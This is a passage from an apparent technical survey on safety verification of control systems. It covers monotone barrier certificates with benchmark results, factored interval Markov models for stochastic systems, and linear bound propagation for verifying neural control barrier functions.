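The boxes and the training can still introduce slack. The corner conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so boxes that are too large can rule out a certificate for a safe system. Training may also fail to find a certificate that exists. Alavi and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes, but the $B$ in the proof above is not continuous because it jumps from low to high, so this result doesn't guarantee that one of these networks can pass the checks.

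### Why the number of samples grows linearly

The table shows the largest runs, with times averaged over ten repetitions. The population model describes interacting species. The ribosome model describes how ribosomes, which build proteins, move along a strand of genetic material. Each variable in the ribosome model is the occupancy of one site on the strand.

| System | State variables | $K$ | Samples | Time |
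|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators, layout of a large power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 s |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Ribosome model | 500 | 2,500 | 8,001 | 3,712 s |
| Ribosome model | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 s |

Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of variables $n$ if the number of boxes doesn't depend on $n$. Every sample count in the table equals $n + 3K + 1$. The $n$ comes from the unsafe set, which needs one box per variable because a state is unsafe as soon as any one variable exceeds its limit. The corners of these boxes require only values of $B$ and no simulation. The other $3K+1$ samples match the states on three runs, one from the top of the starting set and one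 each from the bottom and top of a single box that covers the safe region.

The number of simulated steps therefore depends on $K$ rather than directly on $n$. But a larger network may need a larger $K$, and each of its steps takes longer to simulate. When the number of sites in the ribosome model doubled, $K$ also doubled and the time rose by a factor of 3.8.

With a single box for the safe region, the proof requires only two simulations. The run from the highest start must stay below the limits for the first $K$ states, and the run from the top of the safe region must be below them at step $K$. If both succeed, no training is needed, because the largest of the $n$ variables is already a valid certificate with suitable thresholds. The network that Alavi and colleagues designed includes this maximum as a built-in feature. That may be why it certified the traffic and population networks when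 two other monotone designs did not within 12 hours.

They also compared their method with two older ones on the population model. With two variables, Fossil 2.0, which trains on counterexamples, took 47.5 seconds, and a method based on Lipschitz constants took 85.9 seconds and used a million samples. The new method took 5.2 seconds and used nine samples. With three variables, neither older method finished within 12 hours, and with 50, the Lipschitz method ran out of memory. Neither older method uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of assuming it.

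### The neural controller in the oscillator networks

Only the oscillator networks have a neural-network controller. The population and ribosome models have no input, and the traffic network's input is a disturbance, an inflow that may vary between 0 and 7.5. Each oscillator has a phase between 0 and $\pi/4$, and connected oscillators pull each other towards the same phase. The phases start at or below $\pi/16$ and must not exceed $\pi/8$. The controller can push each phase up or down separately.

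This task is easy despite its size. A controller that always pushes every phase down with maximum force would also keep the network safe, because the other oscillators can't pull the highest phase higher and the model stops phases at zero. The result shows that the proof scales to thousands of variables, but not that it works for controllers with difficult tasks.

The method also requires the controller to be monotone, meaning that it may not push back harder on a phase when that phase rises. Most feedback controllers do this, so the method excludes them even if the closed loop they produce is monotone.

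### Systems that do not preserve order

Alavi and colleagues assume that a system is monotone based on what engineers know about it, because a finite number of simulator queries cannot confirm monotonicity. In their models, monotonicity can depend on the time step. The oscillator networks, for example, are monotone if the time step multiplied by the coupling strength is at most 1. If the assumption is wrong, a certificate that passes every check may be invalid.

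They argue that the assumption loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The usual embedding replaces each variable with an upper and a lower limit, which doubles the number of variables. It also brings back the slack that upright boxes added for the turning square. The theorem then guarantees a certificate only if the embedded system is safe, which it may not be even when the original is. All the published benchmarks are monotone without an embedding, so they don't show how much these drawbacks matter in practice.

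The certificates are also worst-case, so they don't give the probability of failure when a rare input can cause one. Monotonicity can help with computing probabilities too. Dutreix and Coogan, in *Efficient Verification for Stochastic Mixed Monotone Systems*, use a weaker form of it to compute the transition probabilities of an interval Markov chain efficiently.

### Markov models that treat variables separately

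Independent noise is another kind of structure that verifiers can use. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, Mathiesen (2026) uses it both to reduce the memory that interval Markov models need and to tighten their bounds.

With $n$ variables and $k$ slices per variable, an ordinary interval model has $k^n$ cells and stores $2k^{2n}$ numbers for each control action, two for every pair of cells. If the noise is independent across variables, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of the probabilities of landing in each of its slices. A factored model stores only the limits for the slices, which takes $2nk \cdot k^n$ numbers. For six variables with ten slices each, this reduces the total from 2 trillion to 120 million.

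The saving is even larger if each variable depends on only a few others. Mathiesen gives an extreme example with 14 variables, each divided into two slices, where no variable influences another. The ordinary model needs about 537 million numbers. A factored model needs 917,504, or 112 if it also uses the independence between variables.

The bounds get tighter because the ordinary model forgets that the probabilities are products. Suppose that two variables can each stay in their slice or move to the next. The first moves with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and the second with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying the limits gives the intervals of the ordinary model:

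| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Only the first moves | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Only the second moves | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Both move | 0.10 | 0.24 |

If the system fails whenever the first variable moves, the true failure probability is at most 0.6. The ordinary model allows 0.68, because both safe outcomes can take their lowest probabilities, 0.24 and 0.08, at the same time. Mathiesen proves that, with the same cells, the ordinary model built from a factored model's limits permits every distribution that the factored model permits.

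Finding the exact worst case in a factored model is harder because the unknown probabilities multiply each other. The dissertation's algorithm solves a small linear program for each variable in turn. This can overestimate the failure probability, but the result is never worse than the ordinary model's.

In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) tested the method on systems with up to seven state variables. For systems with six and seven, they certified that the controller reaches a goal safely with probability above 0.95, while existing tools gave only trivial bounds. The controllers choose from a finite list of actions and are not neural networks, although some of the systems they control are neural-network models.

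Factoring doesn't reduce the number of cells, and the computing time stays about the same as for an ordinary model, so the method handles seven variables, not thousands. It also requires the noise to follow a normal distribution that is independent between variables, or a mixture of such distributions.

### Larger barrier networks without special structure

When a system has no such structure, verifiers can still try to check certificates faster. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this for plants that move in continuous time according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the control action. A control barrier function $B$ is negative on all unsafe states, the reverse of the earlier convention, and wherever $B(x) \ge 0$ it satisfies

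$$\nabla B(x)\, f(x) + \max_u\, \nabla B(x)\, g(x)\,u + \alpha B(x) \ge 0$$

for a positive constant $\alpha$. At the edge of the certified region, where $B = 0$, some permitted action therefore keeps $B$ from falling. This proves that a safe action exists in every state of the region. It doesn't prove that a particular neural controller chooses that action, so engineers often use such functions in a filter that overrides unsafe actions.

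The condition contains the slopes of the barrier network as well as its values. By the chain rule, these slopes are products of terms from each layer, and linear bound propagation in its usual form can't bound products. Vertovec and colleagues replace each product with linear bounds. If $a$ is at least $a_l$ and $b$ is at least $b_l$, then

$$ab \ge a_l b + a b_l - a_l b_l,$$

because the difference between the two sides is $(a-a_l)(b-b_l)$. When $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.25 too low at the midpoint. When they lie between 0.25 and 0.75, it is only 0.0625 too low. Halving the ranges reduces the error to a quarter, so splitting the state space tightens the bounds quickly.

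Vertovec and colleagues split the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and keep dividing those where the result is inconclusive. A linear bound on a simplex takes its extreme values at the vertices. With four state variables, a simplex has five vertices, compared with sixteen for a box.

They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works directly with the nonlinear conditions, on the same barrier networks. On one with two layers of 64 neurons, the new method took 1.66 seconds and dReal took 635. On another of the same size, the times were 5.83 and 1,820 seconds. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, the new method took 145 seconds and dReal timed out.

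The number of regions mattered more than the size of the network. The largest network needed 9,142 regions, while a network with two layers of 64 neurons, apparently for a cart and pole with four state variables, needed more than three million and took 36 minutes.
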